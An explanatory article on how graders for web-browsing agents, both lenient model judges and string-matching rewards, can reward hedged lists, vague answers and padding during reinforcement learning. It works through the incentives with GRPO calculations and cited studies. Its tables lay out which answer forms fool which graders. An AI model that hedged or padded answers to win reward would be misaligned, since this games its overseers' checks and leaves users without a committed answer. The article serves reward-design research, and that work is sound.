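# Hedged answers and lenient model judges in rewards for web-browsing agents

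## How browsing questions are asked, answered and graded

A web-browsing agent is a language model that can query a search engine, read the pages that come back and decide what to look up next before it answers. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To check an attempt, a second language model decides whether the agent's answer matches the one short answer the developer has stored. An unsure agent can name two or three possibilities, or answer so broadly that nothing in the answer is false, and a lenient check may mark either response correct. A strict check may reject a right answer because the agent used a different name from the stored one.

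### The question and its key

A browsing question has a short answer that is hard to find on the web but easy to check. The best-known collection is BrowseComp, a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing systems) of 1,266 such questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers started from the answer. A writer picked a person, place or thing, chose properties that together fit only that object, and asked what has all of them. In one example, the answer is the title of a short-lived 1990s television series, and the question gives only facts about three of its actors: one came from Tennessee, one had immigrated from the Caribbean, and one had a father who spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Finding the series could mean going through a great many cast lists, but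 checking a title requires looking up only three biographies. The writers also made sure that another person could not answer the question within ten minutes and that the OpenAI models of the time failed to answer it.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a variant of the benchmark with a fixed set of documents to search, that short, verifiable answers allow grading by simple answer matching. The grader does not have to repeat the search or judge an essay.

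However, the mark doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries with all its search tools switched off. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that some answers have also leaked onto the public web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, which can appear in an agent's search results. Scores have risen a lot since BrowseComp's release, when most systems scored below 10% and the best reached about half. By August 11, 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, had measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 with its best search setup.

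A writer who works backwards from a chosen object knows that it fits every clue, but cannot easily know that nothing else does. To build *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart of the benchmark, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) had several strong AI systems attempt 404 candidate questions, then checked by hand whether any answers other than the intended one also met all the clues. They discarded 115 questions, more than a quarter, as ambiguous, but still did not guarantee that every remaining answer was unique.

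BrowseComp is a test set with no training questions. *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebPuzzle, a dataset of about 24,000 training questions and 275 test questions, built to train an agent called DeepDiver. To write the dataset's riddles, a language model picked distinctive facts about an entity, made them vaguer, and kept the entity's name as the answer. The dataset excludes multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because an agent could get them right by guessing.

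One of the riddles asks for a Chinese social media app that drew sudden attention because of a US government ban. Its new users called themselves "refugees", it topped Apple's App Store downloads for a while, ahead of ChatGPT, and its parent company is based in Shanghai. The answer key, which contains the reference answer and any alternative forms, lists 小红书 (the Chinese name), Rednote (an English brand name) and Xiaohongshu (the Chinese name in Latin letters).

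Suppose that four attempts at the riddle end in these four answers:

- "小红书", exactly as in the key.
- "Little Red Book", a literal translation of the Chinese name. It is an alias, another name for the same entity, and the key does not list it.
- "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8". Lemon8 is a lifestyle-sharing app from ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. Both apps are candidates, entities that the agent considers possible answers, and a final answer that names several candidates without committing to one is a hedged answer.
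- "a Chinese social media app". This is a vague answer: true, but too general to pick out the app. It only hands back the wording of the question.

A grader should accept "小红书" and "Little Red Book" as other names for Xiaohongshu. It should reject "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", even though that answer contains the right name, because the person asking would still not know which app it was. The riddle's clue about Shanghai rules out Lemon8, whose owner, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing. An agent that had followed up that clue would have had no reason to mention Lemon8.

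### From response to score

Zhou and colleagues followed BrowseComp in asking for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They then extracted the final answer for grading, using regular expressions (search patterns for text) where models kept to the format. People did this by hand for commercial search products, which followed instructions less precisely.

Next, a language model called a model judge compares the response with the answer key and returns a verdict. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and BrowseComp-Plus uses GPT-4.1. Both use instructions from BrowseComp that limit the judge to checking whether the answers match, without trying to solve the question again. Finally, the verdict becomes a number, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. An agent's accuracy on a benchmark is the average of these numbers.

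Errors can enter at several of these points. If the extraction step keeps only the first name in "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", the comparison step receives a correct answer with no sign of the hedge. "Little Red Book" survives extraction intact, but the answer key doesn't show that this is the same app, so the judge needs that information from another source. Turning a verdict into a number can also discard information. Early in DeepDiver's training, Shi and colleagues used a grader that scored each response from 1 to 10, and any score of 6 or more became a reward of 1, so a response that scored 6 earned the same reward as one that scored 10.

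A false positive is a verdict of correct on a response that should fail, such as "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" or "a Chinese social media app". A false negative is a verdict of incorrect on a response that should pass, such as "Little Red Book". A lenient judge accepts many responses that do not commit to the right answer, so its typical error is the false positive. A judge can be prone to both errors, however, so not every judge can be placed on a single scale from lenient to strict. For example, a judge that only looked for one of the three listed names in the answer would pass "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" and fail "Little Red Book".

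### What the agent learns from a verdict

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from example solutions. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that behavior from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and behavior from low-scoring attempts becomes less likely. One complete attempt at a question during training is called a rollout. The judge's 1 or 0 is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on the final answer.

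One rollout by a research agent often takes hundreds of searches, according to Chen, Faria and colleagues in *DR Tulu 2*. An outcome reward is a single number that gives the same credit or blame to all the text the agent wrote, including its search queries. A grading error can therefore penalize a careful search, if the grader wrongly rejects an alias, or reward a lazy one, if the grader wrongly accepts a hedge.

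Training systems may add other rewards, which can also depend on the grader's verdict. DeepDiver's training gave an extra point to successful rollouts that had used the search engine when every rollout without search had failed. The grader also decided which rollouts counted as successful for this bonus, so a wrong answer it accepted could be rewarded twice.

A common algorithm for this kind of training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. Earlier practice was to train a second network to estimate how well the agent could be expected to do. GRPO drops that network. It has the agent attempt the same question several times and uses the group's own average as the standard of comparison. Shi and colleagues ran 14 rollouts per question. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group has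 mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (a measure of how far the rewards spread around the mean), the rollout's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In an example with eight rollouts on the riddle, two end in "小红书", one in "Little Red Book", two in "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", one in "a Chinese social media app", and two in plain "Lemon8", which is wrong. An accurate judge passes only the first three, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards with $k$ passes among $G$ rollouts as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{15}/8$, about 0.484. Each passing rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or +1.29, and each failing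 one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or −0.77. The table compares these advantages with those from two faulty judges, one that accepts the hedged answers and one that rejects the alias.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Accurate judge | Judge that accepts the hedge | Judge that rejects the alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 小红书 | 2 | +1.29 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Little Red Book | 1 | +1.29 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Xiaohongshu or Lemon8 | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
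| a Chinese social media app | 1 | −0.77 | −1.29 | −0.58 |
| Lemon8 | 2 | −0.77 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the judge that accepts the hedge, "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" rises from −0.77 to +0.77, the same as a committed right answer. Committed right answers fall from +1.29 to +0.77 because the group's average is higher. With the judge that rejects the alias, the agent that found the app and called it "Little Red Book" is pushed away from its behaviour as strongly as the one that answered "Lemon8".

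Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update on a question is proportional to the spread of the group's rewards, and that its direction runs from the average failing rollout towards the average passing one. The spread is the same whether three or five of eight rollouts pass. If accepting hedged answers raises the number of passes from three to five, the multiplier on the update therefore stays the same, but the update favours different behaviour. GRPO cannot detect the change because it relies on the judge's rewards and has no separate check on whether an answer is true. A popular variant omits the division by the standard deviation, $\sigma$, but the hedged answers' rewards would still move from below the group's average to above it.

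When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, the spread is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three (0.95 to the eighth power is 0.66). These groups would have no effect on the agent if the judge were accurate. But if the judge wrongly accepts one hedged answer in such a group, the mean becomes 0.125, the spread becomes 0.33, and the hedged rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 against −0.38 for the other seven. The update then encourages only the hedged rollout, which gets a larger advantage than any rollout in the table. Browsing questions are hard by design, so this case is more worrying than the group with three passes. Shi and colleagues sorted their questions by difficulty to avoid groups in which every rollout scores zero, but they did so because such groups can make training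 collapse.

The same mistakes do limited damage on a benchmark. If a judge wrongly accepts two responses in every hundred, the reported accuracy is two percentage points too high. That is less than the sampling uncertainty in OpenRouter's figure of 89.0%, whose 95% range runs from 86.2% to 91.3%. The error can matter when agents' scores are close, particularly if one agent hedges more than another. But grading doesn't change the agents, and a better judge can regrade the stored responses later.

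When the judge wrongly accepts a kind of answer during training, the update makes that kind more common, so the next round of rollouts contains more of them, and the judge accepts those as well. An error rate of 2% measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Random errors would do less harm, since over many questions they favour no particular behaviour and mostly slow learning down. But if a judge regularly accepts two names joined by "or", the agent can give that form of answer to any question, whether or not it has found the correct one. Shi and colleagues gave preventing "model manipulation" as one reason for moving DeepDiver to a stricter grader in the later stages of training.

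## Why listing several candidates can raise an agent's reward

Hedging can raise an agent's reward even if the judge rejects some hedged answers. A short calculation gives the break-even acceptance rate, which depends on how unsure the agent is.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Suppose an agent has several candidate answers to a question, with probabilities $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \cdots$ of being right. They are different entities, so at most one is right. The judge accepts the right name when it stands alone and rejects any answer that doesn't contain it. When the answer is a list of $k$ names that includes the right one, the judge accepts it with probability $a$.

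An agent that gives only its best candidate earns $p_1$ on average. An agent that lists its top $k$ candidates earns $a(p_1 + \dots + p_k)$. Listing therefore pays when

$$a > \frac{p_1}{p_1 + \dots + p_k}$$

An agent might have three candidate answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, with the remaining 0.20 on entities it has not thought of. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1, the best single guess has an expected reward of 0.40. A list of the top two contains the right name 65% of the time, so it has a higher expected reward than the single guess if the judge accepts more than 0.40/0.65, or about 62%, of lists that contain the right name. A list of all three contains it 80% of the time, so the judge has to accept only more than half of such lists. If the judge accepts all of them, the expected reward is 0.80, twice that of the best single guess.

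An agent that is nearly sure of its answer has less to gain from listing several candidates. If its top three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.03, listing all three raises its expected reward only if the judge accepts more than 92% of lists that contain the correct answer. But if the agent has narrowed the field to five equally likely candidates and can't narrow it further, listing all five raises its expected reward at any acceptance rate above 20%. Hedging is therefore most attractive on hard questions, such as browsing questions.

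A judge may also accept long lists less often than short ones. In the first example, adding a third name raises the chance of including the right answer from 0.65 to 0.80. If the judge accepts 90% of two-name lists, the third name still raises the agent's expected reward as long as the judge accepts more than about 73% of three-name lists.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to offer several plausible answers when information is missing. Their reward works like a judge that accepts every list containing the right answer. One of their tests used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs, asked for three distinct answers, and rewarded the model if any of the three was right. The model's first answer was right 19% of the time, and its list contained the right answer 27% of the time.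 A model trained to give one answer also scored 19%, so the extra eight points came from the additional guesses and not from a better first one. Because the second and third guesses added so little, a judge would have to accept more than 70% of the lists containing the right answer (0.19/0.27) for listing to earn more reward than a single answer.

The agent doesn't need to know any of these numbers, because reinforcement learning favours whichever answers earn more reward. But it can only favour answers that the agent already produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges of mathematics answers and found that a model came to exploit a judge's weakness only on hard questions, and only when the model already produced the faulty kind of answer and the judge often accepted it.

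### Several names for one entity

Suppose now that the judge rejects some aliases of the right entity, so it accepts a correct single answer only with probability $s$. Committing to one answer then earns $s p_1$, and the break-even rate for a list of candidates falls to $s p_1/(p_1 + \dots + p_k)$. With $s = 0.8$, the rate for the three-name list drops from 50% to 40%. This assumes that the judge accepts lists as often as before. If missing aliases make it reject the same share of lists, listing gains no extra advantage.

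The agent can respond better to such a judge by giving several names for its one candidate, such as "Xiaohongshu (小红书, also called Little Red Book)". Suppose the judge accepts "Little Red Book" alone 60% of the time and the longer form 95% of the time. For an agent whose candidate is right with probability 0.40, the average reward rises from 0.24 to 0.38. The user loses nothing and may find the app more easily.

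Giving two names for one app looks much like answering "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8", which names two rival apps, but the second name has a different effect. Two names for one app are either both right or both wrong, so the second only raises the chance that the judge recognises a right answer. Adding a rival app raises the chance that the answer contains the right name, but guarantees that it also contains a wrong one. A judge that rejects every answer with two names would penalise both hedging and the sensible precaution of including an app's other name.

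Some questions ask for several entities, so a list is the right form of answer. *InFact* (2025) gives the example of the awards that Barack Obama has received, and separates such questions from cases where one entity has several names.

### Broader answers

Vague answers can raise expected reward in the same way. A broader answer is at least as likely to be true as the specific one it covers. If it is true with probability $q$, and the judge accepts true but broad answers with probability $b$, it has a higher expected reward than the best specific candidate when $b > p_1/q$. "A Chinese social media app" is certain to be true because that description is in the riddle, so $q = 1$ and the break-even rate is $p_1$. If the agent's best candidate has a 5% chance of being right, the vague answer raises its expected reward when the judge accepts it more than 5% of the time. The agent can also write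 this answer without searching.

Broader answers can still reflect real knowledge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958" in different samples. All three dates were wrong, but "1958" would have been right. They also describe answer keys that mix levels of detail. If the key for the location of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama lists both "Barbican Centre" and "London", the two answers earn the same score, although the first is more useful.

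Their remedy is to order the accepted answers from most to least specific and give the $i$-th level a weight of $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the credit shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second level earns 0.61. An agent trained on this score would still gain by answering one level less specifically if that answer were correct more than 1.65 times as often.

### Penalties for wrong answers

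Under the usual reward of 1 or 0, an agent that admits it doesn't know earns the same as one that is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is then never the best choice for a model that maximises its expected score. They note that this also holds for models that can search, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. *BAPO* (2026) reports that training search agents on correctness alone sharply reduced how often they answered "I don't know".

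A common proposal is to charge for errors. Let an accepted answer earn 1, a rejected answer cost $w$, and an abstention earn 0. An answer that the judge accepts with probability $P$ then earns

$$P - w(1 - P) = (1 + w)P - w$$

on average, which beats abstaining when $P > w/(1+w)$. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, so that answering pays only above 80%. Kalai and colleagues would state the required confidence in the question itself, so that the model knows when to abstain.

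The formula applies to both single names and lists, and it always increases with $P$. The penalty therefore affects only whether the better of the two beats abstaining, not whether committing beats listing. The table shows average rewards for the agent with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15.

| Penalty | One name | Three names, judge accepts 45% of lists with the right name | Three names, judge accepts 90% of them | Abstain |
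|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.28 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −2.20 | −0.40 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, the agent gets the most reward by abstaining if the judge accepts 45% of the lists, and by listing candidates if the judge accepts 90%. A developer who added this penalty to make the agent admit ignorance would get lists instead if the judge were lenient. A penalty of 4 makes the agent abstain even with the lenient judge, but it also makes the agent abstain when it has a single candidate with a 75% chance of being right.

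Penalising each wrong name works better. If the right name earns 1 and each wrong name loses $c$, a candidate that is right with probability $p$ adds $p - c(1-p)$ on average, so it is worth including only when $p > c/(1+c)$. At $c = 0.5$ the threshold is one third, so the agent gives its 0.40 candidate and leaves out the other two. At $c = 1$ the threshold is one half, which two rival candidates can never both exceed. (Answer-level F1, a score for whole lists, also falls with each wrong name.) The judge has to mark each name separately and recognise when two names belong to one entity, or it will penalise aliases.

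Developers can also reward abstentions instead of penalizing errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave search agents a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed $r$ for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, $p$, exceeds $r$, so $r = 0.2$ creates the same incentives as a penalty of 0.25 for wrong answers. When they started reinforcement learning without preparatory fine-tuning, an abstention reward of only 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

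GRPO's formula could explain this. If one rollout in a group of eight abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single hedged answer that the judge accepts. The size of $r$ makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. An agent early in training fails most groups, so this advantage repeatedly pushes it towards abstaining.

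Agents that first learned from 5,000 example searches did not collapse. For them, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.2 increased the share of attempted answers that were right from 55.9% to 64.9%, but lowered accuracy over all questions from 55.2% to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues got a better trade-off by tying the abstention reward to the agent's earlier success rate on each question, with 66.2% of attempted answers right and 52.9% accuracy over all questions. Their reward has no separate category for hedged answers, so the reward for a hedged answer still depends on whether the judge marks it correct.

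### Forms of hedged and vague answers

The table gives an invented example of each form. All the examples respond to the Xiaohongshu riddle except the range, which responds to another WebPuzzle question from Shi and colleagues. That question is about the price of a Halloween night ticket at a theme park in Shenzhen, and its key is 149 yuan.

| Form | Example | How it can earn reward |
|---|---|---|
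| "A or B" | "Xiaohongshu or Lemon8" | Either name may match the key |
| Main answer with alternatives | "Most likely Lemon8, but possibly Xiaohongshu or Bilibili" | The judge may credit an alternative |
| Long list | "Xiaohongshu, Lemon8, Bilibili, Douyin, Weibo, Kuaishou or Zhihu" | One of many names may match |
| Broader category | "A Chinese lifestyle-sharing app" | It is true of the right app and of others |
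| Range | "Between 100 and 200 yuan" | It contains the right figure |
| Claim later withdrawn | "The app is Xiaohongshu, but the evidence is too thin to name any app" | The judge may credit the claim and ignore the withdrawal |
| Successive submissions | "Lemon8", then "Bilibili", then "Xiaohongshu" | The agent can try again after a rejection |

A main answer with alternatives is a borderline case. "Most likely Xiaohongshu, but possibly Lemon8" gives the user one name to act on, and a judge could reasonably grade that name and ignore the rest. Under that rule, the example in the table should fail because its main answer is Lemon8.

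Withdrawing a claim is also different from correcting it. An agent that first writes "Lemon8", notices the clue about Shanghai and ends with "Xiaohongshu" has committed to an answer. A disclaimer can also come before the claim. In *MARO* (2026), an evaluation of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system mostly responded to unanswerable questions by noting that the evidence was missing and then supplying a nearby figure. *MARO* warns that a figure from another year can mislead a reader as much as a confident error.

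Successive submissions are possible only if the training setup allows them. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, let a search agent submit an answer, see a score for how well it overlapped with the key, and go on searching if the score was too low. The reward for correctness was

$$R = r \cdot \alpha^{T}$$

where $r$ is the score, $T$ is the number of submissions and $\alpha$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Take $\alpha = 0.8$ for illustration, and score answers simply as right or wrong. The agent with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 earns 0.32 on average if it submits once. If it works through all three candidates until one succeeds, it earns 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.08, or about 0.56. The discount gives the agent a reason to search longer before its first submission. It doesn't discourage another guess after a failed one, because stopping there would earn 0.

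The last submission contains only one name, but the agent chose it helped by feedback from the answer key, which a real user doesn't have. He and colleagues therefore allowed only one answer in their evaluation. Resubmission during training still seems to have taught the agent something useful, since it scored 70.9% on HotpotQA after training with resubmission and 67.3% after training without it.

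### When a hedge informs the user

A hedge is useful to the user when it depends on what the agent has found. If an agent names two apps only when its search has ruled out the others, the user knows which two to check. This information is lost when the judge accepts any list that contains the correct answer, because the agent then has a reason to list several candidates whether or not it has real doubts. Even the agent that was 90% sure of its first candidate raises its reward from 0.90 to 0.98 by listing three.

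Words such as "possibly" can carry information too. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), one model was right 79.9% of the time when it expressed confidence, 41.7% when it wrote something like "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". But two thirds of its answers had no such wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker signal in the hedges that five open-weight models produced unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

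Numerical confidences can also mislead. In one version of their training, Puri and colleagues had the model state a confidence for each name in its list, and penalised the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome. On the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the confidences still tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer.

Yona and colleagues consider a vague answer trivial if someone could write it without knowing whom the question is about, such as "Earth" for a person's birthplace. "A Chinese social media app" is just as trivial, but "A Chinese lifestyle-sharing app" adds some information. According to *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025), a model that was simply told to be less specific tended to replace names with "someone" or "something".

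In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four models to be vague only when unsure. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each question about a date or place, then taught the model to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of them agreed on. On other sets of questions, all four trained models gave broader answers more often when the original model had been less confident.

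Their evaluation score also gives less credit for vaguer answers. A correct full date scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct decade about 0.36, while any error scores −1 and an abstention scores 0. A model with 30% confidence in the date and 95% confidence in the year would average −0.40 by giving the date and +0.46 by giving the year. If it had 95% confidence in the date as well, it would average 0.90 by giving the date and still 0.46 by giving the year, so it would have no incentive to give only the year.

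## What agents learned under string-matching rewards

Many developers who trained search agents in 2025 used a short program instead of a model judge to compare the text of the agent's answer with the answer key. Such a program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer the same score every time. Its rules also fix how much reward a list earns when it contains the right name, whereas a model judge's score for such a list can vary by chance.

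### Three ways to compare text

The program first normalises both texts, so that trivial differences don't count. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, convert them to lower case and remove punctuation. Many programs also drop "a", "an" and "the". If the key lists several forms, the program usually compares the answer with each of them and keeps the best score. Three comparisons are common:

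- Exact match gives 1 if the normalised answer is identical to a listed form, and 0 otherwise.
- Containment match gives 1 if a listed form appears anywhere in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Token F1 gives a score between 0 and 1 for the words that the answer and the key share.

Token F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the answer's words that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's words that are in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

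$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the key}}$$

Each form in the Xiaohongshu riddle's key is a single word. The four answers from the running example score as follows.

| Final answer | Should it pass? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 小红书 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little Red Book | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Xiaohongshu or Lemon8 | No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
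| a Chinese social media app | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Little Red Book" fails every time because it shares no word with the key. Exact match rejects every alias the key doesn't list, and the other two reject most of them. A longer alias list helps only with the names it includes.

The hedged answer has three words, including the one-word key, so its token F1 is 2/(3 + 1), or 0.5, which is higher than the correct alias's score. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, token F1 gives the hedged answers an advantage of +0.30 and the alias −0.90. Containment gives the hedged answers +1.00 and the alias −1.00. Exact match gives both −0.58, as did the earlier judge that rejected the alias.

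Exact match also marks "Xiaohongshu (小红书)" wrong, because after normalisation it becomes two words and equals no single form in the key. Its token F1 is 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67, the same as for "Xiaohongshu, Lemon8", so token F1 can't distinguish an answer that adds a second name for the right app from one that adds the name of a rival.

Containment also ignores everything around the matching words, so "The app is not Xiaohongshu" passes when the key is "Xiaohongshu". If the program compares characters rather than whole words, "12" passes when the key is "2".

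### How much a list earns

Containment accepts every list that includes the correct answer, so the acceptance rate from the break-even calculation is 1 and each extra candidate can only raise the expected reward. Under exact match the rate is 0, and listing never helps. Token F1 falls between the two. A list of $k$ names separated only by commas, including the right one, scores $2/(k+1)$ if the names are of equal length and share no words.

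The table gives expected rewards for the agent whose three candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, assuming each name is a single word.

| Final answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "A, B" | 0 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| "A or B" | 0 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| "A, B, C" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "A, B or C" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Under token F1, whether this agent gains from adding a second name depends on whether it separates the names with a comma or with "or", because normalisation deletes the comma but "or" counts as a wrong word. With a comma, the second name raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. With "or", a second name never raises the expected score when the names are one word each, because it would have to be more likely to be correct than the first.

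This favors committed answers when the agent is fairly sure, but less reliably on hard questions. With five equally likely candidates, a single guess scores 0.20 on average, while a comma-separated list of all five scores 0.33. Adding "or" before the last name only lowers the list's score to 0.29.

### Long answers in ZeroSearch

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with an outcome reward, using a language model in place of the search engine, which avoided the cost of real queries. In preliminary experiments with exact match as the reward, the agent tended to write very long answers, which raised its chance of including the correct one, even though its instructions asked for a bare answer such as "Beijing". Sun and colleagues then changed the reward to token F1 so that surplus words would lower the score.

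Exact match doesn't explain the padding that Sun and colleagues observed. Their evaluation counts an answer as an exact match only if its normalised form equals one of the normalised reference answers. Adding a second candidate to a correct answer therefore turns a 1 into a 0, so an agent gains nothing from a longer answer. Containment would encourage padding. They may have used containment in the preliminary runs and called it exact match, but they don't define the reward for those runs separately or report answer lengths or scores for them. Their observation is reasonable evidence that a search agent will pad its answers when the reward favours padding, but poor evidence that exact match does so.

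Their main results also can't show how much the change of reward helped, because they used token F1 for every agent they trained by reinforcement learning, including their version of the rival system Search-R1. In the final evaluation, they scored all the agents by exact match. The best agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.9% over seven question sets, against 39.5% for Search-R1 with a real search engine. A long or hedged answer would have scored 0 under exact match, so these agents gave a short, committed answer at least about 40% of the time. The question sets, which include Natural Questions and HotpotQA, are much easier than BrowseComp, and an agent that is usually sure of its answer has little reason to hedge under token F1.

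### Padding in two other tasks

Containment in effect rewards only recall, because it checks that the right words are present and does not penalize the rest. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a recall-only reward on an agent that answers chemistry questions by calling software tools. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. One version of the reward was the fraction of the required calls that the agent made, with no penalty for other calls.

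Dariani and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that ignored precision. After 100 training steps, it made 18.33 tool calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It made 98% of the required calls, but only 20% of its calls were to tools the question needed, down from 85% before training. In 97% of attempts, it reached its call limit without giving an answer. When they added precision to the reward, the agent made about three calls per question and always finished. They did not train the agent on worked examples before these tests, and doing so might have limited the excess calls.

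A precision term doesn't always stop padding, though. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos, using any words. The reward was an F1 score computed over groups of related emotions, so that "happy" and "joyful" counted as the same answer. The model learned to list many emotion words. Adding words from a group it had already named didn't lower precision, because the program merged them before computing the score, and each additional word had some chance of matching a reference emotion.

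Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the reference did. For $m$ words against $n$ in the reference, they tried three factors:

$$\frac{1}{m-n+1}, \qquad \frac{n}{m}, \qquad \frac{\log n}{\log m}$$

For a three-word reference and a six-word answer, the factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three stopped the overlong lists, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The evaluation score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05, so the model had learned to write long lists for a gain of less than one point.

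When a browsing question has one right entity, $n = 1$ and the first two factors both become $1/m$. If a containment reward is multiplied by $1/m$, the expected reward for a list of $m$ candidates is the average of their probabilities of being right. That average can't exceed the probability of the best candidate, so listing several never has a higher expected reward than giving only the most probable one. As with a penalty for each wrong name, the program would have to count entities, not words.

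### Right words in wrong answers

Token F1 also misjudges answers that contain no hedge. Suppose a question leads to the novelist who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, and the key is "Anne Brontë". The answer "Acton Bell", the pen name she used for the novel, would score zero because it shares no words with the key.

| Final answer | Shared words | Words in the answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
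| Anne Brontë | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Brontë | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Emily, Charlotte or Anne Brontë | 2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Emily Brontë | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Acton Bell | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

If the correct answer is "Anne Brontë", a string-matching reward gives 0.50 to "Emily Brontë", her sister, and 0 to "Acton Bell", Anne's pen name. Even "Anne Bronte" scores only 0.50 unless the scoring program removes accents. If four of eight rollouts answer "Emily Brontë" and four answer "Acton Bell", the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.25, so GRPO assigns an advantage of +1.00 to each "Emily Brontë" rollout and −1.00 to each "Acton Bell" rollout. An accurate judge would reward only "Acton Bell", which would reverse the signs.

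Partial credit also weakens the incentive to keep searching. If an agent knows the author is one of the three Brontë sisters but not which, guessing scores 0.33 on average under an accurate judge, and searching until it finds the right one scores 1. Under token F1, guessing averages 0.67 because a wrong sister still scores 0.50, so the extra search raises the expected reward by only half as much. The agent can also score 0.67 by answering "Brontë" without choosing a sister.

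The same thing happens with places. One question in *ZEROSEARCH* is where the father of the singer Clara Novello was born, and the answer key is "London, England". "England" earns 0.67. "Manchester, England", which is wrong, earns 0.50, while "240 Oxford Street, London", the address in one of the search results, earns 0.33.

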